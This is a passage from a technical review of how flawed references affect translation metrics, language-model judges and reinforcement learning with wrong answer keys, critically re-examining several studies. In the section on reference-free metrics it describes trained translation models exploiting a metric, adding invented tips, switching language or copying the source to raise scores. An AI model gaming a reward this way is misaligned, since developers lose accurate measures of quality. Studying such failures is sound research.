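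Average τ was 0.129, 0.141, 0.154 and 0.147 for the four references, and the most expensive one came second, at 0.147. The scholars had often restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which made it harder for the metrics to match them with the more literal machine output. This doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit of paraphrasing in German, because the two studies asked different questions. Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems, where a shared bias towards literal wording can decide the order. Zouhar and Bojar judged single sentences, where few matches make each score less reliable.

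The differences are also small. A τ of 0.129 means choosing correctly 56.5% of the time, and 0.154 means 57.7%. Better references helped, but even with the best ones, the metrics were not far above chance on single sentences.

Correcting a cheap reference helped about as much as buying a better one. Professional editing raised τ by 0.025 for the cheapest translation but by only 0.002 for the scholars' version. Most scores fell after editing, in one case from a BLEU of 37.1 to 31.0, so a high average score does not show that a reference is good.

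Averaging each metric's scores over all four references also helped, raising τ to 0.166, and adding more references gave noticeable gains up to about seven. The German study found no such benefit, probably because ranking a system already averages over thousands of sentences. That averaging cancels most of the random mismatches in wording and leaves mainly the bias that the references share.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) point out in *In the Blind* that earlier findings on reference quality also conflict. Mathur and colleagues found in 2020 that the choice of reference barely changed how well metrics agreed with people. Freitag and another group reported in 2023 that poor references could make a metric much worse. Both can be true if the 2020 references were all fairly good. The small differences in the Czech experiment fit this explanation, since all four of its references came from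 paid translators.

### How often references contain errors

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) uses WMT data to estimate how often human references are wrong. In some WMT campaigns, annotators mark every error in a translation as minor or major. They treat the human reference as another system, so it is scored and ranked with the others.

In 2022 and 2023, the reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs with such data. In 2024, it ranked first in none of the three pairs. It came second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, and the two English–German references came sixth and ninth of 19.

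The share of reference segments with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87%. Both figures above 80% come from the 2022 and 2023 campaigns, in which annotators also marked the most errors in the machine translations, so part of the difference reflects stricter annotation. The 2024 range was 19% to 48%. Many of the errors were minor. Among the seven kinds of error that REBEAL tests, the most common was small surface noise, such as typing and punctuation mistakes, and annotators rated only 1.1% of these as major.

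The paper's subtitle describes human references as "no longer the best translation", but Kanojia and colleagues report that human translation from scratch led all 44 systems in the newer WMT 2026 human evaluation, which covered 16 language pairs. However, human translations were available for only six of those pairs, and the overall averages do not compare every system on the same texts. Together, the results suggest that a single commissioned reference can easily be worse than the best machine translation, but that good human translation is still competitive with the best systems.

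### Seven kinds of contamination

REBEAL is a benchmark of deliberately damaged reference translations. Kim and colleagues started with 705 English segments and human-corrected translations of them into German, Chinese and Korean. They made seven kinds of damaged copy of these references, then scored the same machine translation against both the clean and the damaged versions.

If M(h, r) is the score that a metric gives to translation h with reference r, the two main measures are

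violation rate = share of segments where M(h, damaged) > M(h, clean)

robustness gap = average of M(h, clean) − M(h, damaged)

Suppose one translation scores 80 with its clean reference and 70 with the damaged one, while another scores 80 and 85. The violation rate is 50% and the robustness gap is 2.5 points.

The table gives violation rates as percentages. chrF counts shared sequences of characters, and BERTScore compares words using a language model's internal representations of them. UniTE, xCOMET and MetricX are learned metrics.

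| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor noise (scrambled or missing letters) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Source copy (fragments left in English) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong language (a translation into a third language) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Unaligned sentence (a neighbouring segment instead) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Content addition (a neighbouring segment added) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
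| Polarity flip (a negation added or removed) | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Entity swap (names replaced) | 98 | 95 | 65 | 27 | 23 |

Except for entity swaps, metrics nearly always gave a higher score with the clean reference than with the damaged one. But the size of the drop had little to do with how much the damage changed the meaning. Reversing the meaning of a reference lowered the average MetricX score by 1.2 points on its 25-point scale, while scrambling letters lowered it by 8.1.

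Kim and colleagues treat a positive gap as a sign of robustness, but whether it is one depends on how the metric is used. If a developer doesn't know that a reference is bad, a metric that takes 40 points off a correct translation has failed, even though its violation rate is zero. A metric that relied on the source sentence and ignored the damage to the reference would show no gap. The two measures therefore test whether a metric reacts to a bad reference, not whether it still ranks translations correctly, which is what matters in training.

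The wrong-language result is similarly ambiguous. The learned metrics use multilingual networks, which represent a sentence in much the same way in German and in Chinese. A Chinese reference still has the right meaning, so it may be reasonable for a good German translation to score only slightly lower against it. But the same tolerance is a serious fault when the *output* is in the wrong language.

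### The entity-swap test

Swapping names in the reference raised the average chrF score by 43 points. This is surprising because the swap should remove matches with a fixed translation. Kim and colleagues conclude that every family of metrics fails to detect wrong names and that some even score them higher.

According to their appendix, they made the swaps by using a program called spaCy to find the names in a text and GPT-5.5 to suggest a different name of the same type for each. GPT-5.5 received only the list of names, not the sentence, so everything except the names should stay the same.

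The example in the appendix looks different. The source is "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours." The clean and swapped German references are:

- Clean: "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden."
- Swapped: "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden."

The clean reference contains no name, and nearly all the wording has changed. The second sentence looks like another translation, perhaps "Voll aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden" ("Fully charged, it lasts about 4 hours"), in which the program misidentified "Voll" as a name and replaced it with the surname Weber.

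The scores also suggest that the swapped references were made from a different text than the clean ones. For German, chrF fell by 52.6 points when the reference was in the wrong language. Scores cannot be negative, so the clean references must have averaged at least 52.6. The swapped references scored 32.8 points higher than the clean ones, so they averaged at least about 85 out of 100. The same calculation gives at least 83 for Korean and 81 for Chinese. These figures are rough because the swap test used only segments with names. Two human translations of the same German test set scored only 52 to 60 against each other, so the swapped texts must have been very close to the machine translation under test.

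The effect of the number of names also fits the explanation that the swapped text began as a near copy of the machine translation, since each wrong name would then remove some of the overlap. Scores rose by 49 chrF points for segments with few names and by 33 for those with many. If the wrong names themselves raised the score, the rise should have been larger for segments with many names.

The swaps were therefore probably applied to text close to the scored translation, not to the clean reference. Kim and colleagues do not discuss this, and another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with it. They gave the references to a translation model and measured how far its output moved from the clean reference. The distance grew by 23 to 25 points for six kinds of damage but by only 1.4 points for swapped names. If the swapped names had been in a differently worded text, the output should have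 moved further. The cause remains unsettled, and the 98% violation rate is not good evidence that metrics reward false names.

Wrong names are still a problem. They made up between 3% and 15% of reference errors in the three WMT data sets that count them separately, and 87% of the affected segments contained only one wrong name. Like the wrong date in the BLEU example, a single wrong name reduces overlap only slightly. The swap test cannot measure how large this weakness is.

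### Rankings and naturally flawed references

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems with clean references and again with damaged ones. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most two of the 36 pairs of systems switched order. With references in the wrong language, three or four pairs switched under the learned metrics, but at most one did under chrF.

Entity swaps again had the largest effect, with six to eight pairs changing places under chrF and one to three under xCOMET and MetricX. If the swapped references came from one system's output, that system would rise in the ranking for reasons unrelated to names. These tests also damaged every reference they could, whereas only some segments in a real test set are wrong. The results for the other kinds of damage are reassuring, because even widespread errors hardly changed the ranking when they did not favour a particular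 system.

The final REBEAL test used errors that human translators had made. The 2024 English–German data have two references, and Kim and colleagues treated one as the translation and scored it against the other. They kept the 288 segments where annotators had found no error in the translation, and split them into 73 with a clean reference and 215 with a flawed one.

| Metric | Average score, clean reference | Average score, flawed reference | Correlation with human scores, clean | Correlation with human scores, flawed |
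|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 59.9 | 52.2 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| xCOMET | 0.961 | 0.910 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| CometKiwi (uses no reference) | 0.963 | 0.895 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

chrF agrees weakly with people on sentences with sound references and disagrees with them on sentences with flawed ones. CometKiwi's scores also fell on the second group, even though it never sees the reference. The two groups must therefore differ in more than their references, probably in how hard the sentences are to translate. This difference could explain the whole drop for xCOMET.

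The correlations are difficult to interpret. Annotators found no errors in any of the 288 translations, so their scores should all be the same, and nothing can correlate with a constant. Kim and colleagues do not explain why the scores vary. The group sizes are also odd, because annotators found errors in 48% of the second reference's segments overall but in 75% of its versions of these 288, even though the other translator got these segments right. The test covers only one language pair and one translation, so it adds little to the controlled results. Kim and colleagues call it corroboration, not an independent measurement.

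### Scoring without a reference

Reference-free metrics, also called quality estimation, predict the human rating from the source sentence and its translation. They avoid the errors and style of references, and they work for languages where references are scarce. They can also be about as accurate as metrics that use references. In the Czech experiment, the 2020 version of the metric COMET had a τ of 0.171 without a reference and between 0.172 and 0.185 with one.

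A reference-free score can also help find bad references. Kim and colleagues looked at the gap between a metric's scores with and without the reference. The gap separated clean references from those with untranslated fragments or the wrong sentence, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance.

Without a reference, nothing ties the score to a known good translation, so training can reward errors that the metric misses. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* how training amplifies these errors. They had a model generate eight translations of each sentence, trained it on the one that a reference-free version of COMET scored highest, and repeated the process. They tracked quality with BLEURT, a learned metric that uses references.

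In three of four settings, the proxy score rose while BLEURT fell, because the proxy scored some bad outputs above correct translations. For a Chinese phrase about how to drink Red Label whisky, a correct English translation scored 2.84. Adding five invented tips on responsible drinking raised the score to 5.60, and translating into German instead of English gave 4.58. Such outputs were rare at first, but each one that scored highest in its group of eight became training data, and they suddenly became common late in training.

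In the worst case, BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4, while the standard, reference-based version of COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6 in the same run. COMET is closely related to the training metric and seems to share its tolerance of the wrong language, so a developer who checked progress with COMET would have missed the collapse.

He et al. then rejected any translation that was in the wrong language or had an implausible length. This raised BLEURT in the worst case to 65.9, above the starting policy's score. Professional translators judged the output of another model trained this way to be as good as or better than its starting policy's in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. Because the checks cover only language and length, a translation of normal length that contains invented content can still pass.

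A stronger metric did not solve the problem. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used the reference-free form of MetricX, whose scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). For one English sentence to be translated into Chinese, MetricX gave near-perfect scores to a Korean translation (−2.36), an English paraphrase (−3.08) and a Chinese version with an invented clause (−2.05). In some language pairs, policies trained on such scores ended up repeating the source sentence.

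Their remedy also starts with a language check, and any output in the wrong language gets −25. For the rest, they match words in the source with words of similar meaning in the output. If a of the m source words and n output words have a partner, the reward is

MetricX score + 20 × 2a/(m + n)

Invented clauses increase n and omissions reduce a, so both lower the reward. Liu and colleagues used this reward with GRPO to train an open model on text without translations. Across 1,414 language pairs, the model's average BLEU score rose from 17.3 to 19.5, and its score from a Gemini judge given human references rose from 57 to 67. Neither measure was part of the reward, so the gain is unlikely to come only from exploiting MetricX.

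The same blind spot matters even when no training takes place. For the 2026 WMT campaign, Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references, machine translations that stand in for human ones. They generated up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents and kept the one that ranked best on two reference-free metrics. A language detector flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language, although nine were Indonesian texts that it mistook for Malay. For 51 of the 198 Kazakh documents, the selected translation was in Russian. In one case, the Russian text beat every Kazakh candidate on all three metrics the team had computed, so no reweighting of those metrics would have corrected the selection.

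Subtracting a penalty for the wrong language removed all of these cases, but the metric still selected some weaker candidates. In human ratings, the selected text scored within about two points (out of 100) of the strongest systems when it came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points below them when it came from one of the smaller open models. The strongest systems did equally well on both sets of documents, so the difference came from the choice of candidate.

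Pseudo-references worked as well as human references for ranking systems. On 1,363 segments where both were available, chrF agreed with the human ranking of 30 systems at a τ of 0.83 with pseudo-references and 0.82 with human translations, although people had rated the human translations 5.7 points higher than the pseudo-references. The exception was GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of the pseudo-references. It had the highest chrF score against them but came eighth in the human ratings.

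## Language-model judges given a wrong reference answer

Translation metrics use little beyond the texts they compare, but a language-model judge has also learned many facts in training. If a reference answer is false, the judge can follow it, marking true answers wrong and accepting answers that repeat the mistake. Or it can ignore the reference and grade by what it learned in training. It then accepts true answers when it is right, but grades incorrectly when the reference is correct and the judge is mistaken or out of date.

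Whether a judge should trust the reference or its own answer when they conflict depends on which is wrong more often. Suppose that 5% of references are false, that the judge's own answer would be wrong on 2% of questions, and that these errors are independent. When exactly one of the two is wrong, the reference is wrong 72% of the time, so the judge should rely on its own knowledge. If the judge would be wrong on 20% of questions, the reference is right in 83% of these cases, and disregarding it does more harm than good.

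### The swapped-reference test

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how thirteen judges handle these conflicts. They took about 1,000 short-answer questions from each of three public data sets (NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ) and 452 from a fourth, FreshQA, which labels facts by how quickly they change. They replaced each reference answer with a false one. A "random swap" used another answer of the same type from the same data set, such as one person's name for another. A "plausible swap" used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. They kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own beliefs.

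For each question, GPT-4o wrote one candidate response with the true answer and one with the false answer. Every judge graded both candidates against both references. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the random swap replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an American actor.

| Reference | Candidate | Verdict the study counts as right | Verdict that fits the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
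| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | Incorrect |

The study therefore measures how closely a judge follows the reference. In the last two rows, the verdict scored as correct is always the factually wrong one, so a judge with 30% accuracy under false references gives the factually right verdict 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that facts change and that some data sets use counterfactual answers on purpose. That is reasonable if the reference has more authority than the judge. But if a developer's references contain mistakes, a low score can mean that the judge is accepting true answers that the reference contradicts.

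### What a score of 50% means

The table gives results for six of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, under random swaps. All figures are percentages. "Think" marks the reasoning version of a model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted the true answer despite the false reference | Accepted the false answer that matched it |
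|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 8.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0 | 85.2 | 25.4 | 94.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3 | 58.3 | 76.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 16.1 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 76.9 | 47.1 |

(For Qwen-3-30B-think, the two acceptance rates imply a false-reference accuracy of 84.5%, slightly below the 85.2% that the paper reports.)

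When the reference answer was wrong, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It rejected the false answer 86% of the time even though that answer matched the reference, which suggests that it often relied on its own knowledge. But it also rejected the true answer 85.5% of the time. In effect, it accepted an answer only if both the reference and its own knowledge supported it. Qwen-3-30B behaved the same way.

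A judge that rejects everything does fairly little harm in training, because a prompt whose rollouts all fail adds nothing to a GRPO update. GPT-5 would do more harm with these references. It nearly always accepted the false answer and rejected the true one, so it would consistently reward a policy for the error. Qwen-2.5-72B did best of the six judges, but it still accepted almost half of the false answers.

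A judge's acceptance rate for the true answer minus its acceptance rate for the false one equals 100 minus twice its false-reference accuracy. A judge with false-reference accuracy below 50% therefore accepts the true answer more often than the false one. Six of the thirteen judges were below 50% on SciQ under random swaps, two of them only slightly, but none were below 50% on the other three data sets.

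### Model size and reasoning

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem, because some larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones from the same family. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each of six judges lost when a random substitute replaced the true reference.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
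| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The conclusion holds for the non-reasoning Qwen models, where the larger one did worse on every data set. The reverse is true for the reasoning versions, where the larger one lost about a third as much accuracy on SciQ as the smaller one. GPT-5 lost almost none. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning versions were also trained differently and OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size. But they contradict the claim that the failure is a fundamental limitation of language-model judges. All thirteen judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer reasoning models may well follow the reference as closely as GPT-5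 does. That would make them better graders when the reference is accurate and worse when it is false.

Prompting GPT-4o to reason before its verdict had the opposite effect, increasing its accuracy loss on SciQ under random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Its accuracy with false references was therefore at most 33.8%, so it favoured the true answer by at least 32 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a verdict that followed the reference into one that did not. In all 50, GPT-4o explicitly appealed to its own knowledge.

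Other changes to the prompt mattered as much. An instruction to go only by the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, while a grading prompt from an earlier study raised it to 74.3. A developer can therefore use the prompt to partly control how closely a judge like GPT-4o follows the reference, though none of the prompts made it follow or disregard the reference completely.

### Believable errors

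Real references rarely contain errors as absurd as naming an actor as Mowgli's enemy, so plausible swaps are a better guide to ordinary mistakes. The judges' knowledge protected them less against plausible swaps, which they followed much more often. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy, measured against the swapped reference, fell only to 77.1%. It accepted the false answer 60.5% of the time and the true one 6.3% of the time. Across all 52 combinations of judge and data set, accuracy under plausible swaps was at least 64%, which means that every judge favoured the false answer on average.

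The strength of a judge's belief also seems to matter. Judges departed from the reference more often when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more often for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. In another test, Lee and colleagues took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. Judges were nearly as accurate with the reference that contradicted their answer as with the one that matched it. Lee and colleagues take this to show that judges are reliable when the reference agrees with their beliefs, but it also shows that disagreement alone was not enough to make judges override a reference. They probably also had to be confident in their own answer, or the reference had to be absurd.

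Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured the harm against the facts rather than the reference. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers and graded responses from six language models. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. They also made wrong references by changing the final answer in the correct ones while keeping the style. The table shows how well judges agreed with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, on questions that GPT-4o could answer.

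| Reference given to the judge | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The judge did much worse with a believable wrong reference than with no reference, even on questions it had answered correctly. On those questions, agreement was 0.56 without a reference and 0.22 with a wrong one. An irrelevant reference did not cause such a drop, presumably because it did not suggest a particular wrong answer.

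Wrong references can be common when a language model writes them. GPT-4 wrote the references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Judges seldom override ordinary references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts that found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer to a different reading of an ambiguous question, though the verdict was defensible.

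### References that leave out true answers

Many questions have several acceptable answers, so a reference can also mislead a judge by listing only some of them. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that a judge comparing 624 answers with their references accepted 5 wrong answers but rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. They also tested judges on 26 answers that a public data set had marked wrong but that their annotators found to be true. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

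A match with the reference is therefore better evidence that an answer is right than a mismatch is that it is wrong. In a new sample from the same data set, Feng and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of the answers marked correct were factually wrong, whereas about 30% of those marked incorrect were right. Their grader, FactForm, therefore accepts any answer that matches the reference and checks other answers against retrieved facts before falling back on the judge's own knowledge.

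On 384 answers with human labels, FactForm took an average of 0.08 points off each right answer, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for judges that saw only the references. It was no stricter than the other judges on wrong answers, giving them an average of 0.07 points, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 from the others. A simple comparison with the reference was still more accurate on answers that the data set had marked correct.

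FactForm only partly protects against a false reference. The retrieved facts can keep a true answer from scoring low when it does not match the reference. But a false answer that repeats the reference gets nearly full marks unless the judge detects the error. If it does, the program cuts most of the answer's score to a quarter.

Omissions matter more for summaries, because a short summary has to leave out most of an article. Suppose an article reports that a bridge has closed, repairs will cost £2 million, and a ferry will run until spring. The reference summary mentions the closure and the cost, while the summary being judged mentions the closure and the ferry. Both are accurate, but the reference contains no support for the ferry. If a judge given only the reference treats unsupported claims as false, it rejects a true sentence. More general knowledge would not help, because the claim about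 this ferry can only be checked against the article.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured this effect by having Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in 632 sentences from machine-written news summaries. Human annotators had found an error in about half of the sentences. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences the model flagged and the share of sound sentences it left alone, so 0.5 is chance.

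| Evidence given to the judge | Balanced accuracy | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 93% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | about 95% | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 84% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 93% | 70% |

The judge did no better with the reference alone than with no evidence. The small difference was within the noise, and in both cases the judge flagged nearly everything. Its failure when given both the article and the reference is more surprising, because the article still supported every sound sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the judge compared the two short texts because this was easier than searching the article. The result held up in two repeat runs, but it comes from one judge and one data set, and a second language model decided whether each complaint matched a real error.

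For questions with a single short answer, references helped a great deal. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers, the same judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when given only the question and 0.919 when also given the reference answer. With supporting documents instead of the reference, it scored 0.852. Part of the reference's advantage comes from right answers often repeating it almost word for word. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference than with the documents (88% against 85%).

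A developer can treat a mismatch with the reference as an error only if no other answer is acceptable. The same limit applies to rubrics that developers write from a single reference.

### The judge's own answer as the reference

If no reference exists, a judge can answer the question itself and grade other answers against its own. The reference then doesn't conflict with the judge's knowledge, but it will be wrong wherever that knowledge has gaps. When Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o use this method to choose the correct response from pairs, its agreement with human graders was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it could not. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with a correct human reference than GPT-4o could without one.

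Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested the method with eleven judges. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, it beat ordinary judging when the judge's own accuracy was above about 50%. They expect this threshold to differ between data sets.

Using a judge's own answer as the reference helps because judges without a reference mark too many answers correct. On MMLU Pro, they overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. Their own answer gives them something specific to compare with. This made them much better at spotting wrong answers when their own was right, but when it was wrong, they could reject a correct answer for not matching it.

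Suppose that a judge answers 70% of questions correctly, the policy answers 60% correctly, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. A judge that only compares the two answers then gives the right verdict 82% of the time, and all its errors are rejections of right answers. But models often make the same mistakes, especially when they are closely related. When both give the same wrong answer, the judge accepts it. If the judge gives that wrong answer every time, training on its verdicts would reinforce the mistake.

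A judge may form such a reference without being told to. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash short answers without any supporting evidence. It flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that when the judge saw the question, it worked out its own answer and used that as a reference. The prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment does not establish that this was the cause.

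## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

A language-model judge sometimes overrides a false reference answer, but the programs that check mathematics answers always grade against the stored answer (the key). Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Wrong keys should do lasting harm because they are fixed errors, but one set of experiments in 2025 seemed to show that they hardly matter.

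### Large gains from wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward. To obtain wrong keys, they sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting policy and took the most common answer. They kept only the questions where this answer was wrong according to the stored key, and rewarded rollouts that gave this wrong answer. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

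| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the true key | 29.1 |
| Matching the starting policy's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong key | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For Qwen, wrong keys produced over 80% of the gain from true ones, but Llama and OLMo models trained on wrong keys mostly did not improve or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gain from wrong keys was much smaller on AIME 2025, a contest whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. The true key had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

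Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong keys might help. First, a wrong answer can be close to the right one, so rewarding it also rewards mostly sound reasoning. Second, a rollout must end with an answer the program can read to match any key, so training with wrong keys also reinforces the format.

Shao and colleagues also found that training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python code more often. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) After training on any of the unreliable rewards, the share of answers with code reached about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening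 lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code does not fully explain the improvement, because training on wrong answer keys worked just as well on MATH-500 when they withheld the reward from answers containing Python.

The gains are also large partly because the starting score is low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat what better prompting achieves without it, and they list *Spurious Rewards* among the papers whose baselines they question.

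The gains may also come from memorised test questions. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B was shown the first 40% of a MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest word for word and solved it, which Llama-3.1-8B could not do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that unreliable rewards activate such memorised shortcuts.

In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract. They dropped the result for wrong answer keys and now lead with the coin-flip reward, whose effect they trace to GRPO's clipping. They also warn that large gains on Qwen can arise from rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

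### Checking the wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong keys from the set that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several right answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

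They then checked the whole set in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers to each problem, given the problem and its original key.
2. A program compared the supposedly wrong key with this list.
3. GPT-5 examined the keys that the program still considered wrong, looking for equivalent answers in another format.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's decisions, added any error patterns to its instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

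The last sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The procedure removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems. If GPT-5 Pro listed a false answer as correct, the only effect was to lose a problem, but if it missed a correct answer, a correct key could stay in the "wrong" set.

The first sample suggests this may have happened. If 16.4% of the keys were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. Zhu and Kang describe their figure as a minimum but do not explain the gap.

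They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong keys and compared it with the same model trained on correct keys. The model trained on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics contest. When they mixed correct and wrong keys, the loss rose from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with all wrong keys. Rewarding the model for boxing any answer worked as well as training on the wrong keys or better, by up to 5.6 points.

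Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier findings are invalid. They give strong evidence that the "wrong" set contained correct keys, but these keys probably explain only part of the difference between the two studies. Wrong keys lowered MATH-500 scores by 5 points in the first study and by 9 in the second. If the loss is proportional to the share of wrong keys, replacing 16.4% of them with correct ones would recover only about 1.5 points.

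The length of training may explain some of the remaining difference. Zhu and Kang trained for 600 steps, twice as many as Shao and colleagues. With correct keys, average accuracy kept improving almost to the end, but with wrong keys it peaked around step 200 and then declined, as in other cases of over-optimisation. Stopping earlier would have made the wrong keys look less harmful.

In the second study, wrong keys lost the 10-point advantage over the format reward that they had in the first. This damages the original claim more than the 9-point loss does, because that advantage had suggested that the model learned something about mathematics from the wrong keys.

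Wrong keys also narrowed what the policy could do. The trained policy did better than the starting policy when each had one attempt at a problem, but with several attempts it was up to 6.1 points less likely to get any of them right. Its responses on AIME averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after training on correct keys. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop", in which the policy easily earns rewards for mistakes it already tends to make and so explores less. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, which is unsurprising because the wrong keys were the policy's own most common answers.

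Zhu and Kang also tried five variants of GRPO with half the keys wrong. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. One variant, PGFC, corrects for a known error rate, and they gave it the true rate. But knowing the overall rate does not identify the wrong keys. Simply adjusting the rewards for that rate would change nothing in GRPO as long as a match still scored higher than a mismatch, because normalisation would cancel the adjustment.

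### Errors in human-written database queries

Wrong keys made from a model's own mistakes may not resemble human errors, so Zhu and Kang also tested BIRD, a data set with naturally occurring errors. It pairs questions in ordinary English with human-written queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. A policy earns a reward of 1 if its query returns the same result as the human-written one.

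Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 training questions. One researcher proposed corrections where needed, a second checked them, and a third resolved disagreements. They found that 372 examples (62%) needed correction. They then trained five open models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones.

Models trained on the original data were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on corrected data. PGFC did not reliably help, and models trained with it were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected data. The test set also came from BIRD, but an outside group had already corrected 161 of its 498 questions, and two of the researchers had checked those corrections. Without the corrections, a policy that had learned the annotators' mistakes could have been marked correct for repeating them.

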